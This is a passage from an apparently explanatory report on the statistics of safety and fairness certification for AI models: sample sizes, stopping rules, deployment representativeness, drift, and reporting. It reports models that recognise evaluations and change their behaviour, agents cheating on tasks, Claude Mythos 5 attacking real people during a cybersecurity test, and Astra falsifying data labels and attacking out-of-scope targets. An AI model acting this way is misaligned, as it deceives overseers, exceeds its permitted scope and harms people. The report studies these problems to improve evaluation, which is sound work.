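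With stratified sampling, the number of samples needed depends on what the tester wants to report. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, compares one confidence sequence for the whole population with separate sequences for each of J strata, combined afterwards. In a simple case with equal strata, using separate sequences makes the combined interval at least √J times as wide, and the number of samples needed to reach a verdict grows roughly in proportion to J. With ten languages, the interval is more than three times as wide and the tester needs about ten times as many samples. A developer who claims only an average across languages should sample them in their real proportions and use a single confidence sequence.

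The best division of the sample also changes when every stratum needs its own sequence. Each stratum's share should then be proportional to the two-thirds power of its figure in Neyman allocation. In the earlier example of 2,000 prompts, the borderline requests would get about 802 instead of 707.

### Bayesian stopping rules

Bayesian methods, by contrast, don't adjust for early stopping. Updating a prior with test results gives a posterior distribution for the failure rate, which depends only on the prior and the observed responses. Two testers with the same prior and data reach the same posterior, even if one planned the sample size and the other stopped without a plan. Statisticians call this the stopping rule principle.

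*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when the 97% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, is less than 5 points wide. In nine evaluations of about 2,000 planned trials each, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials. The average score changed by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the posterior to choose the next prompt. To estimate how many prompts in a benchmark have an elicitation probability above a given level, it runs each new generation on the prompt that would reduce the uncertainty most. This took 43% to 44% fewer generations than equal allocation on two benchmarks for agents and over 50% fewer on MT-Bench. It helped little on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, because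 the model refused nearly all of them and no prompt was much more informative than another, a situation safety testers will often face.

Frequentists object that the stopping rule does affect how often bad models pass. Suppose the tester uses a uniform prior and certifies a model as soon as the posterior probability that its failure rate is below 1% reaches 95%. This happens after 298 responses with no failures, 472 with one, 627 with two, and so on. The rule is the same as repeatedly checking the Clopper-Pearson bound, except that each of these thresholds is one response lower, so a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% again has about a 13% chance of passing within roughly 1,050 responses.

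A Bayesian can reply that the 95% applies to certified models as a group, not to any one model. If models' failure rates followed the prior, at least 95% of the certified ones would be within the tolerance. But a uniform prior assumes that half of all models fail more than half the time, which is unrealistic. With the Jeffreys prior, the tester would certify the model after only about 190 clean responses, and a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 15% chance of producing 190 clean responses.

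Pilditch acknowledges that narrow credible intervals may contain the true value less often than stated. In one simulation, nominal 94% intervals contained it only about 80% of the time. This is a particular risk for rates near zero, because a short run without any events makes the interval look precise. The tool therefore requires an interval five times narrower by default when the estimated rate is below 1%. With a uniform prior and independent trials, a run without events would need about 350 responses to meet that requirement, which is reasonable for a tolerance of 1% but far too few for 0.01%.

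Bayesian stopping works well for deciding where to spend a testing budget, because a poor prior mainly wastes some of that budget. An e-process is safer for a certificate that other people have to trust. A developer can still use prior knowledge to choose the bets. If the developer is too optimistic about the model, the wealth grows slowly or shrinks, but the chance of a wrong certificate stays at or below 5%.

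## Checking that the test stands for deployment

A confidence bound applies to the population the tester sampled. Applying it to another population requires a linking assumption, meaning a reason to believe the two populations are alike in whatever affects the behaviour.

Kaur shows why with a construction in which all of a model's failures occur on inputs that are almost absent from the test but make up nearly all of deployment. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to every request in Swahili and to no others, and one test prompt in a million is in Swahili. A test of 29,956 prompts then has a 97% chance of finding no harmful answers. The resulting certificate for a tolerance of 0.01% is correct, because the harm rate in the test population is one in a million. But if 99% of the chatbot's users write in Swahili, 99% of the answers they get will be harmful.

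A linking assumption can take the form of a number. If no kind of request is more than M times as common in deployment as in the test, then

harm rate in deployment ≤ M × harm rate in the test population

With an M of 10, certifying a tolerance of 0.01% in deployment requires certifying 0.001% in the test, which takes 299,572 harmless generations instead of 29,956. If 1% of deployment requests are of a kind that the test lacks, no value of M is large enough. The harm rate in deployment could be up to one percentage point higher than in the test, which is 100 times the tolerance. Forecasts of a model's worst prompt also assume that the test and deployment populations match.

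### Two benchmarks and 9,089 real requests

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by the words the prompts share and by a neural network's representation of their meaning. On both measures, benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to 0.19 with each other but about 0.06 with the real queries. By other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so a tester cannot treat them as two samples of the same deployment population.

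When a benchmark's prompts are worded differently from real users' prompts, a developer has to justify applying the benchmark result to those users, even though the harm rates may be the same.

The comparison also covers only ordinary use, but deployment includes deliberate attacks. A benchmark of harmful requests could differ greatly from ordinary traffic and still resemble what attackers send, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show whether it does, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

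### Replaying past traffic

The most direct remedy is to draw the test prompts from real requests. OpenAI does this by taking recent conversations, removing the old model's reply and having the new model write another. This avoids the bias in tests that people write to look for particular failures. Such tests may be a poor guide to how often those failures occur across all use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* checks such predictions against what happened after release. In 8 of the 11 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay's estimate was closer to the new rate than the previous model's rate was. It was also more accurate than an estimate from deliberately challenging prompts in all 4 cases where the two were compared. Both comparisons use few cases, and a method no better than the previous rate would be closer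 in at least 8 of 11 cases about 11% of the time.

A tester who wants independent observations should take one reply per conversation, and preferably one conversation per user. Replay also tests only the next reply. In real use, the user would respond to the new model's answer, and the conversation might then differ from the logged one. Last year's log also doesn't contain requests from people who start using the chatbot next year.

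### Reweighting a test to match traffic

A developer with an existing test can instead weight its results to match known traffic shares. Each prompt gets the weight

w = share of its category in traffic / share of its category in the test

and the estimated rate is the weighted average of the results. The cost is a smaller effective sample size, which survey statisticians approximate as

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

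Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, 990 in English and 10 in other languages, but half of the chatbot's traffic is in other languages. Each English prompt gets a weight of 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.01, or 50. The weights add up to 1,000. Their squares add up to about 25,250, and the ten non-English prompts account for 25,000 of that. The effective sample size is the square of the first sum divided by the second, 1,000,000/25,250, or about 40.

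| Prompts in other languages, out of 1,000 | Effective sample size | Margin of error for a rate near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 200 | 640 | ±3.9 points |
| 50 | 190 | ±7.1 points |
| 10 | 40 | ±15.6 points |

Adding 9,000 more English prompts would leave the effective sample size at about 40, because half of the estimate would still depend on the ten prompts in other languages. Adding 490 prompts in other languages would raise the effective sample size to about 1,330.

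The approximation assumes the behaviour varies about as much in every category, and it is unsafe for rare harms. If none of the 1,000 answers is harmful, putting 40 into the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of about 7%. But ten harmless answers in the other languages are compatible with a harm rate of up to 26% in those languages, and so with an overall rate of up to 13%.

Reweighting corrects only for categories that the developer has measured and that contain at least one test prompt. If the test's ten foreign-language prompts are all short factual questions, giving them more weight still leaves out the long personal conversations that people have in those languages.

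### Ordinary and hostile use

A single harm rate for all traffic depends on how many users are trying to cause harm:

overall rate = a × hostile rate + (1 − a) × ordinary rate

where a is the hostile share of requests. Suppose 5% of hostile requests and 0.002% of ordinary ones draw a harmful answer. If one request in 1,000 is hostile, the overall rate is 0.007%, within a tolerance of 0.01%. If that becomes five in 1,000, the rate rises to 0.027% although the model has not changed. Attackers also adapt, so they will send more of whatever works.

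The developer can therefore do better by making two claims, one for ordinary requests and one for hostile use. A random sample from the logs can support a bound for ordinary requests. For hostile use, the developer can name the attack methods, state the success rate for each, and limit the claim to those methods. Kaur recommends also reporting how consistently the model refuses reworded versions of the same request, and how much more often attacks succeed when they come from families held out of the test. A model that has learned to refuse particular phrasings may still answer the same request when it is put in the past tense or made part of a role play.

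### Models that recognise a test

Even a test with the right mix of requests can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

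A model that suspects it is being tested may not act differently, and the evidence on how much behaviour changes is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task they could complete by cheating. Adding a line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers one environment.

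Models can also behave worse in evaluations than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared the decisions six models made in safety evaluations and in comparable real use, after running into warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted its results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. This may explain the drop that peralice found, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

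Anthropic scored transcripts from Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit with tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of them, the score indicated that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. A certifier needs to know how much the behaviour changed and in which direction, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of either.

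### Why more samples do not help

Suppose a model is always harmless when it recognises a test, recognises 96% of test prompts, and never mistakes a real request for a test. If the other 4% of prompts are otherwise typical, the harm rate in the test is

0.04 × the harm rate in deployment

If a test of 29,956 generations produces no harmful ones, it bounds the rate of harmful generations at 0.01% in testing but at 0.25% in deployment, which is 25 times higher. Certifying 0.01% in deployment would take about 749,000 harmless generations. It would take about 30 million if the model recognised 99.9% of the prompts as tests, and no number would be enough if it recognised all of them. The tester also does not know the recognition rate exactly, and the prompts that pass as real are probably not typical of deployment.

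Kaur makes the same point in terms of information. If a model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is being tested, the test results depend on the model only through that policy. However many results the tester collects, they cannot give more information about the model's safety than the choice of policy does.

Harmful behaviour in a test is informative even if the model suspects that the test is simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its cybersecurity test. In replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating undesired behaviour as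 important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Harmless behaviour deserves less trust when the model suspects a simulation, because the suspicion may be what caused it.

Tests built from real traffic reduce the problem by giving the model fewer clues that it is being tested. In the OpenAI paper on simulated deployment, the model judged that it was being evaluated about as often in replayed conversations as in production, which was not the case in traditional evaluations. Equal rates remove one known cause of differences in behaviour, but they do not prove that the model behaves the same way in both settings. An agent's work is harder to replay than a conversation because the test must convincingly imitate the files, websites and programs that the agent used.

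A tester can measure the remaining effect by running the same tasks with and without a cue that the model is being tested. Detecting an effect as large as the one in peralice's experiment with 80% power takes about 31 independent runs per condition. Detecting a fall in a harm rate from 0.01% to 0.002% would take about 147,000 per condition, so for rare harms the tester mostly has to rely on realistic prompts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits.

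### Changing the model after the audit

A company can also pass an audit with one model and deploy another. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room this leaves. They consider a company that must keep its decisions on the audited cases but can change all the others. Even if the auditor chooses the cases as well as possible, the company can increase the demographic parity gap by at least

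(N − B) / s_max

where B is the number of audited cases and s_max is the size of the larger group. N is the number of decisions that the company could reverse to widen the gap, which are rejections in the favoured group and acceptances in the other.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, 5,000 from each group, and the audited model accepts half of each. N is 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000. After an audit of 1,000 well-chosen applications, the company can still create a gap of (5,000 − 1,000)/5,000, or 80 percentage points. If the auditor picks the 1,000 at random, only about half are decisions the company would want to reverse, so the possible gap is about 90 points. To limit the gap to 5 points, the auditor needs 4,750 well-chosen applications. A chatbot will receive far more requests than anyone can audit, so by the same argument an audit would barely limit the gap its developer could create.

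This is a worst case, because it assumes the company can build a model with any pattern of decisions. In experiments with simple classifiers and neural networks, the gaps Verma and colleagues could create were consistently smaller than the theoretical limit. Larger audits reduced the gaps further but did not eliminate them.

The statistics from the random sample were valid for the model that the auditor saw, but the company then replaced that model. To catch this, the auditor can sample the deployed model again through accounts that the company cannot distinguish from ordinary users' accounts. With ten applications per group, a gap of 80 points would be obvious.

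### Updates that preserve a certified property

Many changes to a model are legitimate, and a rule that froze all its answers would block them. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, propose that the owner tell the auditor which models it might switch to. The auditor then uses one set of labelled cases to find the candidates whose parity gap matches the audited model's to within ε. For a finite list of candidates, the sample needed to find one such model is on the order of

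(18/ε²) × ln( 8 × number of candidates / δ )

where δ is the chance of error. Taken at face value, with 1,000 candidates, an ε of 5 points and a δ of 5%, the formula gives about 86,000 cases. With a million candidates, it gives about 136,000, since the number of candidates enters only through its logarithm. For infinite lists, the requirement grows with a measure of how many different patterns of group treatment the candidates can produce. If the complexity of the candidates has no limit, no sample is large enough.

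In Ajarra and Basu's experiments, the audited model was a logistic regression, and the candidates were small neural networks or random forests. With 1,000 samples, the error in the parity gap was 2.3 points on one dataset and 0.8 on the other. They leave language models to future work. A chatbot developer rarely has a list of every version it might release, but it can test each new version once it is built.

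### Measuring drift between versions

Asking the old and new versions the same questions is the efficient way to test an update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) did this with two small open models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples. One set of 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, tested whether a model declines chances to expand its own resources or access. Only the 30 questions, not their paraphrases, count as independent.

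Kaplan first compared each model with itself. Across 40 model configurations, two samples from the same configuration differed by 0.6 points on average. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, as expected by chance. A tester who skips this step can mistake ordinary randomness for drift. Results for one unchanged model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so the tester should run both versions of a model on the same server.

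The smallest drift that a test detects with 80% power is 2.8 standard errors of the paired difference. This was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B with step-by-step reasoning on, and 8 points in one comparison with reasoning off, where the answers varied more. When Kaplan found no drift, he reported the smallest margin at which the equivalence test would pass. In the comparison where the smallest detectable drift was 8 points, certifying with 80% power that drift is below 5 points would take about 84 questions instead of 30.

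The setting matters as much as the sample. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen on medical advice, varying the share of it that was subtly harmful, and measured the change in points relative to a version trained only on correct advice:

| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the 75% version was within 3 points of the control and would have passed a 5-point equivalence test. With reasoning off, the same model was 30 points worse, so a few hundred tokens of reasoning had hidden most of the change. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so developers should test every setting they let operators use.

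A drift test needs to measure each certified behaviour separately, because in a preliminary run the average over seven kinds of behaviour did not change while some of the individual ones did. Most of the noise came from the models rather than the judge, so adding questions helps more than improving the judge. But adding questions will not reveal a kind of change that the judge cannot detect.

Small drifts also add up. If five updates each lower a rate by 3 points, each can pass a test that allows a 5-point change from the previous version, even though the total drift is 15 points. Developers should therefore compare each update with the version they originally certified.

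A drift test is of little use for rare harms. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. At a tolerance of 0.01%, a new version needs its own full test unless the developer can justify reusing some of the earlier evidence.

### When to test again

Any change to the model's weights should trigger a new test, even if the training data look harmless. In Kaplan's exploratory results, fine-tuning on correct medical advice reduced refusals of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off.

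| What has changed | What to test |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Paired comparison with the certified version, and a full new test for rare harms |
| Reasoning, temperature, standing instructions, tools or filters | The same, in the new setting |
| The mix of topics, languages or users | Reweighted old results, plus new prompts where the old test has few |
| Known methods of attack | The claim about hostile use |

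To account for changes in traffic, the developer can recalculate the weights each month and collect new prompts once the effective sample size falls below what the claim requires. A new category of traffic needs its own sample straight away.

Companies that use a model through another firm's service may not know when it changes. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. Such companies therefore need scheduled tests as well as triggered ones. Twelve monthly tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm about an unchanged model 46% of the time, so monthly testing requires a sequential test or a stricter threshold each month.

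## Combining the claims in one plan and reporting the result

Suppose a developer wants to make three claims about version 1.0 of an invented chatbot:

- **Political balance:** between 45% and 55% of its answers to users' political questions lean left.
- **Group gaps:** when employers use it to screen job applications, the share it recommends for interview differs by less than 5 percentage points between any two of eight groups (women and men in four age bands).
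- **Harm:** fewer than 1 in 10,000 of all its answers are harmful.

The developer writes down the tolerances, error rates, sample sizes and pass rules before the main test. Kaur recommends registering these choices publicly so nobody can reframe a claim after seeing the results.

### Sharing the error rate

How the developer will publish the claims determines whether they have to share an error rate. If the chatbot must pass all three tests to get a single certificate, each test can use the full 5% error rate, as when certifying political balance on each of several topics.

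This developer wants to publish every claim that passes, even if another fails. If all three claims were false and the developer tested each independently at 5%, it would publish at least one of them up to 14% of the time. It therefore splits the 5% into 1% for political balance, 1% for group gaps and 3% for harm. The chance of publishing any false claim is then at most 5%, even if the tests share data. At the prices below, the separate claims cost about $13,700, compared with $10,700 for the single certificate. The exact split has little effect on the cost, since equal shares would cost about $13,900.

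The Holm procedure, which Chandrahas's software offers, is an alternative to giving each claim a fixed share of the 5%. With three claims, the one with the strongest evidence has to pass at a third of 5%, the next at half of 5% and the last at the full 5%. This is never stricter than an equal split, but fixed shares make it simpler to give confidence bounds that all hold at the same time.

The developer has to correct for every claim it tested, including those it didn't publish. Chandrahas reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU and corrected for comparing all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including one of 1.3 points that would have been significant if it had been the only one tested.

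### The pilot and the prices

The pilot generates five answers to each of 100 political questions and 100 job applications. The estimated within-prompt correlation is 0.3 for political lean and 0.4 for recommendations. With only 100 prompts for each, the true values could be as high as about 0.4 and 0.5, so the plan uses those higher values. People also label one answer to each political question, and the judge agrees with them 90% of the time. The chatbot recommends about 20% of the applications. The harm test takes one answer per request, so it doesn't need a correlation estimate.

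Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a 250-token request with a 500-token answer costs 2.2 cents. The judge is a cheaper model at $2 and $10 per million, the prices Willison (2026) gives for Sol in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*. Each judgment uses 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, which cost 0.4 cents. The remaining prices are assumptions: $2 to find and check a political question, 10 cents to prepare a job application, 1 cent to draw a request from the log, and $3 for a human label.

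### Sizing each test

For political balance, the cost formula gives 11 generations per question, and the tester uses ten. People label one answer to each of 1,000 questions, and the tester combines the labels with the judge's verdicts by PPI++. With 1,100 questions, the standard error is

√( 0.8² × 0.115/1,100 + 0.09/1,000 ) = 1.25 points

where 0.8 is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, 0.115 is the variance of one question's average, and 0.09 is the variance in the labels that the judge cannot predict. The claim passes if the estimated share is between 47.9% and 52.1%. Using human labels alone would take about 1,580 questions and cost $7,900 instead of $5,490, so the judge saves less than a third.

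For group gaps, the best number of generations is about two, and each group needs 2,500 applications. The claim passes if the largest observed gap is at most 2.7 points. The chatbot gives each recommendation as a yes or no, which a program can read, so the test needs no judge or human labels. If a judge had to interpret free text, the human labels would cost far more than everything else. With a squared correlation of 0.7 between the judge's labels and people's, Kim's limit implies at least 8,000 human labels, or $24,000.

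For harm, the developer first collects 200 harmful answers from other models. The judge flags 190 of them, so it catches at least 90% of such answers, at 99% confidence. That uses 1% of the 3% error rate and leaves 2% for chance in the main sample. Allowing one confirmed harmful answer then takes

n = 5.83 / (0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 65,000

generations, each to a different user's request. The judge also flags about 1% of harmless answers, or 650. People review these mixed with 150 unflagged answers, so that they cannot tell what the judge decided.

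| | Political balance | Group gaps | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Prompts | 1,100 | 20,000 | 65,000 | 86,100 |
| Sample per group | – | 2,500 | – | – |
| Generations per prompt | 10 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total generations | 11,000 | 40,000 | 65,000 | 116,000 |
| Human labels | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance that a good model passes | 90% | 90% | 87% | about 70% for all three |
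| Cost | $5,490 | $2,880 | $5,340 | $13,710 |

A good model here is exactly balanced, treats the groups equally and gives one harmful answer in 100,000. The pilot adds about $530. Human labels make up $6,000 of the total, and generating and scoring all 116,000 answers costs less than $3,000.

### Which samples can serve two claims

If 1% of requests are political, the 65,000 requests in the harm sample include about 650 political questions. These are a random sample of what users ask about politics, so the tester can use them for both claims. The tester generates nine more answers to each one and needs to find only 450 more questions. Only the first answer to each of the 650 counts toward the harm claim.

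The other samples cannot be added to the harm test. Nearly half of the combined 116,000 answers would be about politics or job applications, many of them repeats, and these provide little evidence about the requests where harm is likely. Counting all 116,000, with none harmful, would misleadingly lower the upper bound on the harm rate from 1 in 14,900 to 1 in 26,700.

The harm sample also can't be used to test the group claim. If 0.5% of requests are job applications, the sample contains only about 325 of them, or about 40 per group, and the log does not record the applicants' groups. If the developer used the pilot answers to choose the judge or adjust its instructions, the judge will look more accurate on those answers than it is, so the developer needs to label new answers to measure its errors.

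### Cutting the budget to a tenth

Suppose the developer has only $1,370 left after the pilot. That is too little to test any of the original claims, even alone and with the full 5% error rate. With 80% power, testing group gaps would cost about $1,900 and testing political balance $2,900. A zero-failure test for harm would cost about $3,200.

Cutting the sample to a tenth makes the margin for a share or a difference about 3.2 times as wide, but it makes the tolerance for a rare harm ten times as high. For political balance, the margin would grow from 5 points to 16, and a claim that between 34% and 66% of answers lean left is hardly worth making. The developer should drop the political balance claim and report the pilot's estimate as uncertified, with its margin of error of about 8 points.

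The group claim can keep its 5-point tolerance if it covers fewer comparisons. Comparing only women with men, using 1,000 applications from each and an error rate of 2%, costs $290 and gives a model with no gap between them a 76% chance of passing. This comparison could miss a gap that affects only older women, so the published claim should not mention age. Narrowing the claim is better than widening the tolerance to fit the budget, which the European Medicines Agency calls bad practice.

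That leaves enough for a harm test with a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, which takes 6,500 generations and 280 human labels and costs about $1,070. Passing it supports a much weaker claim than passing the full test. A chatbot with a harm rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass this test 87% of the time but the full test less than 2% of the time.

### Two outcomes

Suppose the developer uses the full budget and the first two claims pass. The estimated share of left-leaning answers is 51.2%, with a 98% interval from 48.3% to 54.1%. The largest gap between groups is 1.9 points, with an upper limit of 4.2 points. The developer can publish both claims whatever the result of the harm test.

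In the first outcome, people find no harmful answers in the harm sample. The developer can write:

> At 97% confidence, version 1.0 gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests of the kind users sent in October 2026. This is based on 65,000 requests, each answered once, with no confirmed harmful answers.

The developer can add the upper bound, which is 1 in 14,900. Writing "Version 1.0 gives no harmful answers" would misreport the result, because the test cannot show that. Kaur similarly advises laboratories to state the claim a result supports instead of writing that they observed no harmful outputs.

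In the second outcome, people confirm two harmful answers. The chatbot fails, because the plan allowed one. The permitted sentence is:

> The test did not certify that version 1.0 gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 10,000 such requests. People confirmed two harmful answers in 65,000, so the rate could be as high as 1 in 7,700 at 97% confidence.

Two harmful answers in 65,000 give a fair estimate of the rate, 1 in 32,500, which is well within the tolerance, but the data do not rule out a rate above it. The result does not show that the chatbot exceeds the tolerance either, since a model with a rate of one harmful answer in 100,000 would fail this test 13% of the time. Still, the developer cannot simply extend the sample and test again, and a retrained chatbot would need new tests for all three claims.

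### The minimum report

A reader who wants to check these sentences needs the figures behind them. For the first outcome, the report would contain:

| | Political balance | Group gaps | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Political questions, October 2026 log | Job applications received in 2026 | All requests, October 2026 log |
| Unit of analysis | Question | Application | Answer |
| Counts | Judge: 5,610 of 11,000 answers lean left; people: 512 of 1,000 | Lowest group: 970 of 5,000 recommended; highest: 1,065 of 5,000 | 0 confirmed harmful of 65,000 |
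| Generations per prompt | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.40 | 0.50 | Not needed |
| Judge error | Disagrees with people on 10% of answers | No judge | Misses 10 of 200 known harmful answers; flags 1% of harmless ones |
| Stopping rule | Fixed size, one analysis | Fixed size, one analysis | Fixed size, one analysis |
| Bound | 48.3% to 54.1% | Largest gap at most 4.2 points | At most 1 in 14,900 |

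The report should also give the model version, the temperature, the standing instructions and the definition of a harmful answer. Chandrahas's software prints a comparison on one line with the difference, its interval, the p-value and the sample size. This works well for a headline result, but a certificate also has to include the tolerance and the population.

Kaur's template for reporting a test that found no harm has 22 fields to fill in for each model and category of harm. They include the counts, the generations per prompt, the correlation, the power of the test, the likelihood ratio of the result, and how far the test prompts are from each kind of deployment traffic. They also include two upper bounds, an exact one from the raw counts and another that allows for correlated answers.

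Kaur considers this largely a matter of reporting what a laboratory already has. Laboratories do have the counts, but they need to run new experiments on reference models to get the success rates of a red-teaming campaign. The template also has no field for the judge's error rates or the stopping rule. The minimum report should include both, because the bound and its error rate depend on them.

### What laboratories report now

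Published reports have usually fallen short of this. Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator in nine disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published from 2023 to 2025.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more exact counts, from a replay of 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to the company's coding agent, Codex. A monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of those by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tasks are independent, the difference is 3.8 standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance. But tasks from the same project probably resemble each other, and a design effect of 4 would be enough to make the difference non-significant. The card does not report the correlation between tasks, so readers cannot check whether the design effect is that large.

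The card also includes counts from outside testers. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do. If those runs are independent, the rate with that prompt is at most 0.015%, at 95% confidence, but only for this one task. Apollo does not consider the low rates substantial evidence of alignment, partly because Astra often said in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity tests, Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 2 of 500 runs even when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, which is compatible with a rate of up to 1.3%.

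Other results in the same card are harder to use. A table on simulated office work reports a 0.0% rate of destructive actions for Astra but doesn't give the number of runs. The number matters because the true rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 independent runs without a failure, but only 0.03% after 10,000. The jailbreak results do include 95% confidence intervals. OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts do not represent ordinary traffic, and six days after publication it added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

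The summary of Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the cybersecurity results in words, such as the claim that Mythos 5.1 "substantially outperforms" an earlier model on almost all of the tests. Readers need the individual results to judge how certain that claim is.

For the later Mythos 5.2, cheema criticises confusing wording and incomplete disclosure in the results on awareness of being tested. The share of affected transcripts was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Chance could explain this 7-point gap, depending on the number of transcripts. With 200 independent transcripts per model, the margin of error for the gap would be 9.6 points, larger than the gap. With 1,000 per model, it would be 4.3 points.
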